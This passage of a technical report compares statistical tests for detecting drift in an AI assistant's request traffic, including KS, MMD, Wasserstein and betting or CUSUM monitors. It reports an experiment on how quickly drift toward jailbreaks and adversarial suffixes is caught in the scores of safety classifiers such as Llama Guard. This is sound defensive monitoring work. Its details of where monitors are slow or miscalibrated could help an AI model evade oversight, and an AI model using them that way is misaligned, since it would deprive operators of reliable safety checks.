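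For each test, the team searched for the drift strength ε at which the average statistic over 100 trials reached the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. At that strength, the test raises an alarm in roughly half of all trials, so a smaller ε means a more sensitive test.

For alterations with a known formula, they also ran the likelihood-ratio test, which has the most power but needs the exact probability densities of both distributions. An operator never knows these densities, so the test serves only as an upper bound on the other tests' power.

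The five tests included the sliced Wasserstein distance, MMD, and two that average the KS statistic, one over the coordinates (mean KS) and one over random directions (sliced KS). The Bonferroni-corrected tests described earlier instead raise an alarm if any single coordinate has a large gap. Averaging works better when a drift affects many coordinates slightly, and every alteration in this benchmark affects all the coordinates.

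### The Fréchet Gaussian distance

The fifth test summarises each sample by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and then computes the squared Wasserstein-type distance between two normal distributions with those values:

FGD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single coordinate, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

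The earlier example of "child" and a sedative's name shows what the covariance term adds. Each word appears in 10 percent of requests before and after the drift, so the means are equal and each variance stays at 0.09. The covariance between the words rises from 0 to 0.09 when they start to appear only together. The distance is then 0.36 − 2√(0.09 × 0.18), or about 0.105, while the KS gap for each word is zero.

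The Fréchet Gaussian distance can't detect a change that leaves all means and covariances the same. Estimates of it from finite samples also tend to be too large. Grossi and colleagues corrected this by computing the distance at several sample sizes and extrapolating linearly. As with the Wasserstein distance, a permutation test doesn't need the correction.

### Results in 20 dimensions

The table gives the smallest detectable ε for mixtures of five normal distributions in 20 dimensions, with 50,000 points per sample. The last column shows the time Grossi and colleagues needed to find each test's threshold by running the test on 10,000 pairs of samples without drift.

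| Test | Shifted means | Changed spread | Changed correlations | Normal noise | Time for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KS | 0.0048 | 0.0018 | Not detected | 0.0075 | 155 s |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.19 | 338 s |
| Sliced KS | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 509 s |
| Fréchet Gaussian | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.0055 | 0.18 | 2,795 s |
| MMD | 0.044 | 0.0092 | 0.017 | 0.44 | 13,860 s |
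| Likelihood ratio | 0.0002 | 0.00007 | Not available | Not available | Not available |

Mean KS was about ten times as sensitive to shifted means as most of the other tests, and it was also the fastest. But it could not detect changed correlations. Its threshold for that alteration was ε = 1.001, but the correlations disappear by ε = 1, and beyond that the alteration also stretches the coordinates, which is what mean KS detected. The Fréchet Gaussian distance was the most sensitive to changed correlations, three times as sensitive as MMD.

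Grossi and colleagues attribute the success of mean KS to the several peaks in the mixtures. The widths of those peaks probably helped too. They drew 100 standard deviations at random between 0 and 1 (one for each of five components in 20 coordinates), so the narrowest peak typically has a standard deviation of about 0.01. A shift of 0.005 moves that peak by half a standard deviation, which changes the order of many values, but the Wasserstein distance measures it as a move of only 0.005.

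This advantage disappeared on the correlated normal distributions, which have no narrow peaks. With the same dimension and sample size, the smallest detectable shift was between 0.048 and 0.060 for all five tests, each with an uncertainty of about 0.02. The Fréchet Gaussian distance was again the best at detecting changed correlations, at 0.005 compared with 0.028 for the sliced Wasserstein distance. Embedding coordinates rarely have very narrow peaks, so these results are probably a better guide to drift in text than the mixture results.

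The likelihood-ratio test detected shifts about nine times smaller than mean KS did on the correlated normal data. Much of this gap arises because mean KS doesn't use advance knowledge of what the drift looks like. Increasing the sample size from 20,000 to 50,000 points reduced the smallest detectable shift by about 30 percent for each of the five tests. At that rate, mean KS would need nearly 300 times as much data to close the ninefold gap.

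Grossi and colleagues computed MMD with a polynomial kernel, (x·x′/d + 1)⁴, because it has no bandwidth to choose. This kernel can't detect differences beyond the fourth moment, and they left a comparison with characteristic kernels to future work. Their MMD results therefore don't apply to the Gaussian kernel, though the running time does carry over, since both kernels compare every pair of points.

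### Units and software can change the ranking

The scale of the features can strongly affect the power of a distance-based test. One set of jet data has three features, including a momentum with large values and an angle with small ones. When Grossi and colleagues rescaled each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, the smallest detectable change in correlations fell from 0.22 to 0.006 for the Fréchet Gaussian distance and from 0.31 to 0.05 for the sliced Wasserstein distance. Mean KS gave the same results for nearly every alteration, because it uses only the order of the values. An operator who runs a distance-based test on embeddings or mixed features should therefore rescale the coordinates first, using the pooled data or a separate set of earlier traffic so that both samples are rescaled in the same way.

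The speed ranking also changed. The team had a finite set of jets, so they resampled the data instead of generating new points, and their software could not run mean KS efficiently in parallel under resampling. On the three-feature data, 1,000 repeats took 1,907 seconds for mean KS and 129 seconds for the sliced Wasserstein distance. A permutation test also resamples, so the 155 seconds in the table may be too low for an operator with similar software.

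### Adding a classifier

*Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2025) added a classifier-based test to the benchmark. The classifier is a weighted sum of thousands of Gaussian kernels, and its output estimates the log ratio of the two densities. The test inserts this estimate into the likelihood-ratio formula.

The team trained the classifier on both full samples and scored it on the same data, which avoided the power lost by splitting the samples. The test is still valid because the team set its threshold by retraining the classifier on each pair of samples without drift. A penalty on large weights also kept the classifier from separating the samples perfectly, which would have made the statistic useless.

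One run of the classifier test on the 20-dimensional mixtures took 6.2 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for MMD and 0.016 seconds for mean KS. Finding the classifier test's threshold took about 17 hours, and choosing the classifier's settings required further runs on data without drift.

On these mixtures, the classifier detected shifts of 0.0025, about half the size that mean KS could detect, and changes in correlation of 0.0015, about a quarter of the size that the Fréchet Gaussian distance could. It did worse than mean KS on both kinds of noise. The number of alterations on which it was the most sensitive test fell sharply in the data with the most features:

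| Data | Features | Alterations on which the classifier was best |
|---|---|---|
| Whole jets | 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Correlated normal distribution | 20 | 7 of 7 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 20 | 5 of 7 |
| Particles within jets | 90 | 2 of 7 |

Grossi and colleagues describe the classifier as the most robust test overall and report no specific failures. With 90 features, however, it was the least sensitive of the six tests to the power 1 − ε, and the Fréchet Gaussian distance was more than four times as sensitive as the classifier to changed correlations. They attribute its lower sensitivity to the difficulty kernel methods have in high dimensions and suggest pretrained networks as a possible remedy. A 768-dimensional embedding would probably make this problem worse unless the operator reduces its dimension first.

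### Evidence from embeddings

The physics benchmark includes neither deep kernels nor text. The closest large comparison on embeddings is the evaluation of DriftLens, a drift detector for classifiers of text, images and audio, in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025). DriftLens reduces the dimension of the classifier's embeddings, fits one normal distribution to the reference data and another to each window, and raises an alarm if the distance between the two exceeds a threshold. This is the same idea as the Fréchet Gaussian distance. DriftLens also fits a separate distribution for each predicted label, which shows which labels the drift affects.

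DriftLens outperformed earlier detectors in 15 of 17 cases. It took at most 0.2 seconds, was at least five times faster than the others, and produced a distance that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the severity of the drift. These results suggest that means and covariances capture much of the drift in a classifier's embeddings. But those embeddings tend to move a long way when inputs shift between known classes or a new class appears. The embeddings of an assistant's requests may move less when nurses start asking about doses.

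*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested MMD on synthetic embeddings with 768 coordinates and 500 inputs per sample. An approximation with 500 random Fourier features led to the same decision as the exact MMD in all three scenarios, with far less computation. The choice of bandwidth mattered more than the approximation. With a bandwidth of at least half the median distance, the test detected both mild and severe drift in every trial. At a quarter of the median, its power fell to 6.5 percent for mild drift and 51.5 percent for severe drift, because a bandwidth that small makes almost every similarity close to zero.

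*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) proposes a test that blends each reference input with each window input and adds noise. The test compares blends that are mostly reference with blends that are mostly window, which have the same distribution if there is no drift. It requires no training, and the paper reports that it matches or outperforms the leading kernel tests. But it uses every pair of inputs from the two samples, which is 100 million pairs for two samples of 10,000. Its guarantee of optimal power also assumes that the difference between the two densities is very smooth, with more than 576 derivatives in 768 dimensions.

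Neither the physics benchmark nor these studies compared deep kernels, classifiers and separate KS tests on the same text embeddings, so choosing among them for an assistant's traffic still depends on theory and results from other kinds of data.

### The test families side by side

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. T marks entries from theory or calculation, and M marks entries from experiments. Each sample has n inputs with d coordinates, and L is the number of random directions.

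| Test family | Cost of the statistic | Cost of the threshold | Drift it detects best | Drift it misses | Minimum useful sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate KS tests | d·n·log n (T) | None with Bonferroni (T) | Shifts in a few coordinates (T) | Changed correlations (M) | 100 (T) |
| Fréchet Gaussian distance | n·d² + d³ (T) | Full recalculation per shuffle (T) | Changed correlations (M) | Changes with equal means and covariances (T) | More than d (T) |
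| MMD, Gaussian kernel | n²·d (T) | n² per shuffle (T) | Shifts spread over many coordinates (T) | Changes of shape in a few coordinates (M) | 200 (T) |
| MMD, learned kernel | Training, then n² (T) | n² per shuffle (T) | Structured changes, as in images (M) | Most drift if training data are scarce (M) | More than 250 (M) |
| Exact Wasserstein | n²·d + n³ (T) | n³ per shuffle (T) | Moves larger than the gap between neighbours (T) | Moves smaller than that gap (T) | Exponential in d at worst (T) |
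| Sliced Wasserstein | L·n·(d + log n) (T) | L·n per shuffle (T) | Changed spread (M) | Small shifts in one coordinate (T) | More than MMD for shifted means (M) |
| Classifier | n × weights × training passes (T) | Almost none with held-out data (T) | Structured changes (M) | Patterns the model can't learn (T) | 350 (T) |

The figures of 100, 200 and 350 are the approximate numbers of inputs per sample needed for 80 percent power when one of 768 independent coordinates shifts by one standard deviation. The classifier figure assumes a linear model and an even split between training and testing. The tests' order depends on the drift. If the same total shift were spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, MMD would still need about 200 inputs, but separate KS tests would need several thousand.

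The Fréchet Gaussian distance requires a minimum sample size for a different reason. Greco and colleagues note that a covariance matrix has full rank only if the sample contains at least as many independent inputs as coordinates. With fewer, some directions appear to have no variance. Keeping only the first 100 principal components lowers the minimum to about 100 inputs, but the test then can't detect drift in the discarded components.

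### A budget for 10,000 embeddings

Suppose a company compares 10,000 stored embeddings with 10,000 recent ones, each with 768 coordinates, and uses 1,000 shuffles to find the threshold. The table gives the number of operations in billions, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. All figures are calculated, not measured.

| Test | Computing the statistic | Finding the threshold |
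|---|---|---|
| Separate KS tests, Bonferroni | 0.2 | 0 |
| Largest KS gap over all coordinates | 0.2 | 15 |
| Linear-time MMD | 0.015 | 0 |
| MMD with 500 random Fourier frequencies | 8 | 20 |
| Sliced Wasserstein, 1,000 directions | 16 | 20 |
| Full MMD, reusing the kernel table | 154 | 200 |
| Full MMD, recomputing the table | 154 | 154,000 |
| Fréchet Gaussian distance | 12 | 12,000 |
| Classifier with 100 hidden neurons | 230 | 0.01 |
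| Exact Wasserstein | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier trains on half the data for 100 passes, and only the held-out labels are shuffled. Retraining it for every shuffle would take 230 trillion operations. The count for the Fréchet Gaussian distance includes the covariance matrices but not the matrix square root, which adds several billion operations each time.

For MMD, each of the 200 million similarities takes 768 operations to compute but only one to add up. Reusing the table, as described earlier, means computing them only once. With B shuffles, this reduces the work by a factor of about

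B·(d + 1) / (B + d),

which is 435 here. The total falls from 154 trillion operations to 354 billion, and the p-value is exactly the same.

Chaibub Neto (2024), in *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem*, reduces the work a little further. The usual method builds one table for the pooled data, with 400 million entries in this example. He shows that three smaller tables with 300 million entries in total are enough, one for each sample and one for the pairs between them. Software that computes each pair only once already avoids this extra work. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) describes reading the table in its stored order and looking up each input's new label along the way, which avoids copying the table and lets several processor threads work at once.

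Grossi and colleagues could not reuse a table in this way because they drew new samples for each of their 10,000 repeats. Their time of 13,860 seconds is therefore longer than an operator would need for a permutation test on a single pair of samples. However, with 50,000 inputs per sample, as in their experiment, a reusable table would take 40 gigabytes of memory at 64-bit precision, even if it stored each distinct pair only once.

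If the table doesn't fit in memory, forms of MMD that need less computation avoid storing it but lose some power. Cross-MMD, the split-sample test described earlier, needs no shuffling, so the computer can discard each similarity after using it. In the experiments of *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022), its power was within a factor of √2 of the permutation test's. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) reports that a related statistic did about as well as cross-MMD in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions. The related statistic always had more power than the linear-time and block estimates and slightly less than the full MMD with 200 permutations. Another approach compresses each sample to a smaller representative set before testing. *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) analyses this approach and gives a power guarantee for learned deep kernels.

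### The cost of the embeddings

All these counts exclude the operations needed to compute the embeddings. An encoder the size of BERT-base has about 85 million weights in its layers and uses each once per token. A 200-token request takes about 17 billion operations, so a window of 10,000 requests takes about 170 trillion. The reference embeddings are stored, so the company computes them only once.

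Full MMD with a reused table adds about 0.2 percent to the compute needed to embed the window. The sliced Wasserstein test adds about 0.02 percent, and the Fréchet Gaussian distance adds about 7 percent. Without reuse, MMD would nearly double the total compute, and exact Wasserstein would multiply it by about seven.

At this scale, exact Wasserstein and wasteful implementations of the other tests take too much compute, but compute is no reason to prefer KS over MMD. The company has enough compute to run several tests that miss different kinds of drift. For example, it could combine the largest KS gap, which detects a strong shift in a single coordinate, with the Fréchet Gaussian distance, which detects changed correlations. Running each at a significance level of 0.025 keeps the overall false-alarm rate for the window at or below 5 percent.

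## Running the test continuously without constant false alarms

The false-alarm rates so far apply to a single comparison. A company that monitors its traffic repeats the comparison every day, or even after every request, and each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. If it runs a valid test at the 0.05 level on 100 independent days without drift, the probability of at least one false alarm is

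1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 percent,

and the expected number is five. Real days are not quite independent, because they share a reference sample. If that sample happens to be unusual, false alarms come in clusters.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. The population stability index, with a cut-off of 0.2, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 rows, on 29 days with 100 rows, and on almost none with 250 or more. By the chi-squared approximation described earlier, 100 rows should have produced false alarms on at most about eight days, so rare categories missing from the small batches probably caused many of the rest.

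KS tests and MMD raised alarms on fewer than one day in 30, although a test at the 0.05 level would average 1.5 days in 30. But MMD was also insensitive to real drift, detecting almost nothing even when everyone's age rose by 20 years. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction over the features reduced false alarms, but the study's tables show the same counts with and without it. Correcting over features also doesn't account for repeating the test every day.

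### Spreading the error over time

The simplest fix is a Bonferroni correction over days instead of coordinates. For 100 days, each daily test uses a significance level of 0.0005, which limits the chance of any false alarm in that period to 5 percent. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the KS threshold rises from 0.061 to 0.091, so detecting the same drift takes more than twice as much data.

This correction requires an end date. A company without one can give day *t* a fraction 6/(π²t²) of the total, since these fractions add up to 1 over infinitely many days. But the KS threshold then reaches 0.116 on day 100 and 0.134 on day 1,000, so the test becomes less sensitive the longer the system runs.

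Industrial quality control usually sets a different target. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) describes it as fixing the average run length, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and then minimizing the detection delay. A daily test at level α on independent days has an average run length of 1/α days, or 20 days at α = 0.05. An average run length of one year requires α = 0.0027 and a KS threshold of 0.081, which never has to rise.

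Controlling the average run length gives a weaker guarantee than capping the probability of a false alarm. If false alarms come one year apart on average, the chance of one within the first year is about 63 percent. That is acceptable if an alarm means an afternoon of reading for someone, but not if it automatically suspends a product.

### Overlapping windows

Some companies want to test after every request, using the latest W requests as the deployment window. Neighbouring windows share all but one request, so their test results are nearly identical, and a Bonferroni correction across all the tests would be far too strict. A threshold chosen for the first window alone doesn't give a known false-alarm rate, because passing one test makes passing the next more likely.

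Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, set the thresholds by simulation:

1. From N stored reference inputs, draw N − 2W + 1 at random to serve as the reference.
2. Treat the other 2W − 1 as a short stream without drift, and slide a window of W inputs along it.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and set the first threshold so that a share α of the runs exceeds it.
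4. Discard those runs, set the next threshold from the remaining ones, and continue through all W positions. The last threshold then applies for good.

The probability of a false alarm is then about α at every step, so the average run length is about 1/α. On artificial data, the measured average was within roughly 1 percent of the target, while two older detectors missed theirs by 19 to 25 percent. This accuracy did not reduce the method's power to detect drift. Cobb and colleagues also ran the method on tissue scans from several hospitals, with a target of 5,000 scans between false alarms, and measured an average of 4,949. When scans from a new hospital began to arrive, the method raised an alarm after 53 scans on average.

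These results assume independent inputs. Chat traffic isn't independent, so its thresholds need more realistic simulated streams, as described below.

### Testing by betting

Sequential tests avoid the problem of repeated checks by accumulating evidence in a way that stays valid whenever the operator looks at it. One family of these tests is modeled on a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

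Suppose the monitor pairs each new request with a randomly chosen, previously unused reference request, and the gambler bets that the new one is longer. Without drift, each is equally likely to be longer (a coin toss settles ties). The gambler starts with wealth of 1 and stakes 20 percent of the current wealth on each bet, so a win multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. The bet is fair when there is no drift because the expected multiplier is ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1.

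If the new request is longer in each of the first five pairs except the third, the wealth goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.44, 1.15, 1.38 and 1.66. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 0.05.

This threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. In a fair game, if a gambler's wealth starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. For example, a gambler who plans to stop on reaching 20 still has an expected wealth of at most 1, because stopping can't make a fair game profitable. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 1/20, that outcome alone would push the expected wealth above 1. The inequality covers the whole future, so the operator can check the wealth after every request. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the bound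 is quite tight in practice.

If drift makes the new request longer in 70 percent of pairs, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

0.7 ln 1.2 + 0.3 ln 0.8 = 0.061

per pair, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 49 pairs. At 60 percent, it takes about 149. The test thus stops early when the drift is large and continues when it is small, without a sample size fixed in advance.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, replace length with a function g that the test learns from earlier pairs. For a reference input x and a new input y, the wealth is multiplied by

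1 + λ · (g(x) − g(y)),

where g lies between −½ and ½ and λ is the stake. They use an estimate of MMD's witness function for g, which gives a sequential kernel test that needs no reshuffling. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) bets on a classifier's predictions instead.

The monitor must set g and λ before it receives the pair. Leong found a program that broke this rule by letting the current observation influence the stake. In a fair coin-tossing game, the program's expected wealth after one step was 1.5 instead of 1, and it raised false alarms in 40 percent of 500-step runs. The corrected version raised them in 0.7 percent.

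### What an estimated reference does to the guarantee

The bet in the example is fair because each pair contains a fresh reference request. A monitor with 10,000 stored requests therefore runs out after 10,000 pairs. Betting that a new request is longer than the reference requests' median length doesn't use them up, but a median from a finite sample is slightly wrong. With 500 reference requests, the share of ordinary traffic above the estimated median typically differs from 50 percent by about 2.2 percentage points. A gambler who learns to exploit this error increases their log wealth by about 0.001 per request and reaches a wealth of 20 after roughly 3,000 requests, even if nothing has changed.

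Leong measured a similar effect on the scores of safety classifiers. Over 500 steps, a betting test with a nominal rate of 5 percent raised false alarms in 0.0 to 0.8 percent of runs when given the true mean score, and in 1.0 to 4.5 percent when using a mean estimated from 500 scores. With 2,000 scores, the range was 0.2 to 2.2 percent. These rates all stayed below 5 percent only because the runs were short.

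### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale compares each input with all those before it, so it doesn't need an estimated reference. A martingale is a gambler's wealth over time in a fair game. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Each input gets a score, such as its distance to the nearest neighbour in a separate set of older inputs. Its p-value is the share of inputs so far with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

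The gambler bets that they are not. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is 1 to bet on high p-values, −1 to bet on low ones, and 0 to sit out. The method splits its starting wealth equally among the three and shifts 1 percent of it at each step, so that it can change direction. A p-value of 0.9 multiplies the first account by 1.4 and the second by 0.6. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at a wealth of 100 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever being false.

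Keeping only the p-values discards information, which allows the martingale to grow. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale that uses the full data and is fair under every exchangeable distribution almost surely never moves from its starting value.

The method has two weaknesses. First, new inputs join the pool, so after a while the new distribution no longer looks unusual and the wealth stops growing. A weak drift may therefore never trigger an alarm. Second, the wealth shrinks when there is no drift, which delays later alarms. In the request-length example, the typical wealth after 1,000 pairs without drift is about 10⁻⁹. If 70 percent of new requests are longer from then on, the wealth has to recover first, and the alarm takes about 386 pairs instead of 49.

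### CUSUM and restarting the bet

CUSUM (cumulative sum), a procedure from 1954, solves the problem of lost wealth. Applied to a bet, it tracks the largest ratio of current wealth to the wealth at any earlier time, which is the same as topping the wealth up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the ratios instead of taking the largest.

Because of the extra money, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and a false alarm will eventually happen. Vovk and colleagues show that with a threshold of c, both procedures have an average run length of at least c inputs. In the example, with a threshold of 10,000, the test runs for an average of at least 10,000 pairs before a false alarm, and it detects the 70 percent drift after about 150 pairs, however long the quiet period was.

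*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of guarantee on three labeled datasets. Shiryaev–Roberts, with an average run length of 20,000, detected drift with a delay of 102 to 156 inputs. Plain martingales, with a 1 percent cap on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, took 116 to 190 inputs. The gap would probably be wider for a system that runs for years, because the plain martingale would lose more wealth before the drift began.

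The older form of CUSUM works directly on a score. It standardises each score to a value z and computes

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k),

where k is an allowance that keeps the sum near zero in ordinary traffic. It raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a threshold. As *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out, the standard theory makes strong assumptions about the distributions both before and after the change. An operator who knows neither has to set the threshold by simulation.

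### Streaming MMD

Recomputing MMD from scratch after each request is too slow because it compares every pair of inputs. When one request enters the window and another leaves, only the similarities involving those two requests change. Cobb and colleagues use this to update the full estimate in a number of operations proportional to N, the number of reference inputs, instead of N². With 10,000 reference inputs, each update requires tens of thousands of similarity calculations rather than a hundred million or more.

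*Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024) describes the scan B-statistic, which compares the latest block of inputs with several reference blocks and averages the results. It is one of the two detectors that missed their target run length in the comparison above. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) combines the kernel with CUSUM, comparing incoming inputs with a stored sample from before the change. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) uses random frequencies and lets the operator either cap the false-alarm probability or set a minimum average run length, assuming independent inputs.

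*Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that summarises the stream in windows of exponentially growing size, so memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The method tests for a change within the stream, so it can't replace a comparison with the fixed reference sample.

The table compares the guarantees.

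| Method | Guarantee without drift | Effect of a fixed or estimated reference | Effect of dependent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test, Bonferroni | Caps the chance of any false alarm before a set date | None if each daily test is valid | Invalid if requests within a day are dependent |
| Betting on pairs | Caps the chance of any false alarm, ever | Bets become unfair if the monitor estimates the reference | Invalid |
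| Conformal martingale | Caps the chance of any false alarm, ever | No proof if the pool is frozen | Invalid unless the inputs are exchangeable |
| Conformal CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | Average run length of at least c | No proof if the pool is frozen | Invalid unless the inputs are exchangeable |
| Score CUSUM or streaming MMD, simulated thresholds | Average run length close to a target | Simulation can allow for it | Wrong thresholds unless the null streams have the same dependence |

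### Four safety classifiers on simulated streams

In the study of safety classifiers described earlier, Leong also measured how long a monitor takes to raise an alarm and how often the alarm is false. Each of the 800 streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Leong used the first 100 or 200 scores as the reference and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of the largest KS statistics in 50 null streams.

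The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, but 106 runs failed because of false alarms, which is why the success rate given earlier was 86.8 percent. Of these, 61 had false alarms only before the shift, 38 only on the matching stream without a shift, and 7 in both cases. The average delay in successful runs was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

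The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift:

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Mixed language | Long contexts | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The detection delay measured on one classifier does not reliably predict the delay on another. Paraphrases of harmful prompts took two to three times as long to detect with the two large classifiers (Llama Guard and ShieldGemma) as with the small ones. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an algorithm adds to mislead a classifier, took longer to detect than any other shift with DeBERTa, but less time than any other with Llama Guard.

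False-alarm rates on the matching streams ranged from 2.0 percent for Text-Moderation to 9.5 percent for DeBERTa. Random error in the thresholds could explain much of this spread. If the threshold is the second largest of the maxima from 50 independent null streams, the true false-alarm rate has a 90 percent chance of being between 0.7 and 9.1 percent.

More varied harmless traffic caused a more serious problem. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, code and creative writing, and scored them with DeBERTa. The KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6 percent. The mixture excluded prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, which removed 62 percent of the creative writing. Real traffic would include those prompts, so a monitor calibrated on cleaner data might raise even more false alarms.

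### Low contamination

Another simulation mixed a constant share of shifted scores into the stream, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The windowed KS test, with 100 scores per window, needed a 20 percent share of shifted scores to detect the drift in at least 80 percent of streams. CUSUM needed only 4 percent, but took about 930 inputs to raise an alarm. At 12 percent, CUSUM raised an alarm after 88 inputs, while KS took 1,421 and detected the drift in only 55 percent of streams.

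CUSUM does better because it adds up small amounts of evidence over hundreds of inputs, while a window of 100 drops older evidence. Even so, at 4 percent, about 37 inputs of the new kind would have passed before the alarm. The simulation used artificial scores and only 20 shifted streams per setting, and it started every detector at the moment of the shift. On the mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM had a false-alarm rate of 100 percent in one run and 6.6 percent in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results, so an operator should check CUSUM on realistic null streams before relying on it.

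A smaller experiment applied MMD to the classifiers' embeddings. MMD detected all 120 shifts at the first window checked, which contained 100 prompts, all of them shifted. The KS windows mixed old and new prompts, so the two tests' detection delays aren't comparable. MMD's false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 10 percent, measured on only 30 windows per classifier.

The betting test also detected all 120 shifts, but KS needed fewer prompts on average (27.5 compared with 35.7) when both used the same 500 reference scores. An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage for betting at low contamination, but it gave KS only 100 reference scores. With 500, KS detected the shift in all 10 streams at 30 percent contamination, up from 4, so enlarging the reference sample mattered more than changing the test.

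The study has a single author, and its latest version lists 19 corrections to the previous one, including several withdrawn results. A software error also forced a rerun of all 800 cases, but the success rate only changed from 86.6 to 86.8 percent. The shifts consisted mostly of harmful prompts, but the software cut texts off after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 long-context prompts.

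### Reweighting after an alarm

A monitor can try to adapt to drift instead of stopping at an alarm. It estimates the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common each input is in new traffic than in old, and gives old examples more weight if they resemble the new ones. Prinster and colleagues use these weights in a weighted conformal martingale. When the mix of patients changed in a medical spending dataset, the standard martingale raised an alarm, although the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time. The weighted version adapted and did not raise an alarm. Its guarantee requires accurate weights, and a later correction to the paper added a condition on how the data depend on the past.

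Leong found that accurate weights are hard to get from embeddings with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A logistic regression estimated the ratio by learning to distinguish old prompts from new. For three of the four classifiers it separated them perfectly, so it gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new. All the weights then fell to the minimum of 0.1 that the software allowed. Equal weights are the same as no reweighting, and no error message appeared. The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size

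(Σw)² / Σw²,

was at its maximum of 300, which normally looks like a good result.

The weights can collapse even without drift, because the regression can overfit its training data. When Leong split harmless prompts into two random groups, the regression on Text-Moderation's embeddings was 94 percent accurate on its training data but no better than chance on new data. On public jailbreaks, reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components raised the share of prediction sets that contained the correct label from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90 percent. With 128 components, the weights collapsed again for both. However, the old prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how well reweighting works under input drift alone.

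### Cycles, repeat users and duplicates

Suppose coding requests make up 40 percent of traffic on weekdays and 20 percent at weekends. A company's reference sample covers whole weeks, so coding requests make up 34.3 percent of it on average. If the representation separates coding requests from others, the KS gap is at least 0.143 on a typical Saturday. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the threshold is 0.061, so the test raises an alarm almost every weekend. The weekday gap of 0.057 also triggers alarms on more than 40 percent of weekdays.

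One solution is to make each window a whole week. Another is to compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays, which gives faster answers but leaves less reference data for each comparison. A betting test can pair each new request with a reference request from the same hour of the week, so the bet stays fair even as traffic changes from hour to hour. Shekhar and Ramdas extend their test to distributions that vary over time in this way.

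Repeat users reduce the information in a window. If each user sends m requests and two requests from the same user have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent requests. With 10 requests per user and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so 1,000 requests contain about as much information as 270 independent ones. If the same correlation holds across the whole range of scores, a KS test with the usual 5 percent threshold has a false-alarm rate of roughly 70 percent.

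Betting tests can also raise false alarms when requests aren't independent. In the example with request lengths, 17 wins in a row multiply the wealth by 1.2¹⁷, or about 22, which is enough for an alarm. If the pairs are independent, any given 17 bets have a 1 in 131,072 chance of all winning, but one user who pastes in 17 long documents can easily produce such a run. Placing one bet per user instead of one per request prevents this.

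Exact duplicates are the extreme case. If a script sends the same prompt 50 times in a window of 1,000, those copies alone can create a KS gap of 0.05. The operator can keep one copy of each prompt per user in both the reference sample and the window. The operator can also monitor the number of duplicates separately, since a sudden rise may matter.

### Building realistic null streams

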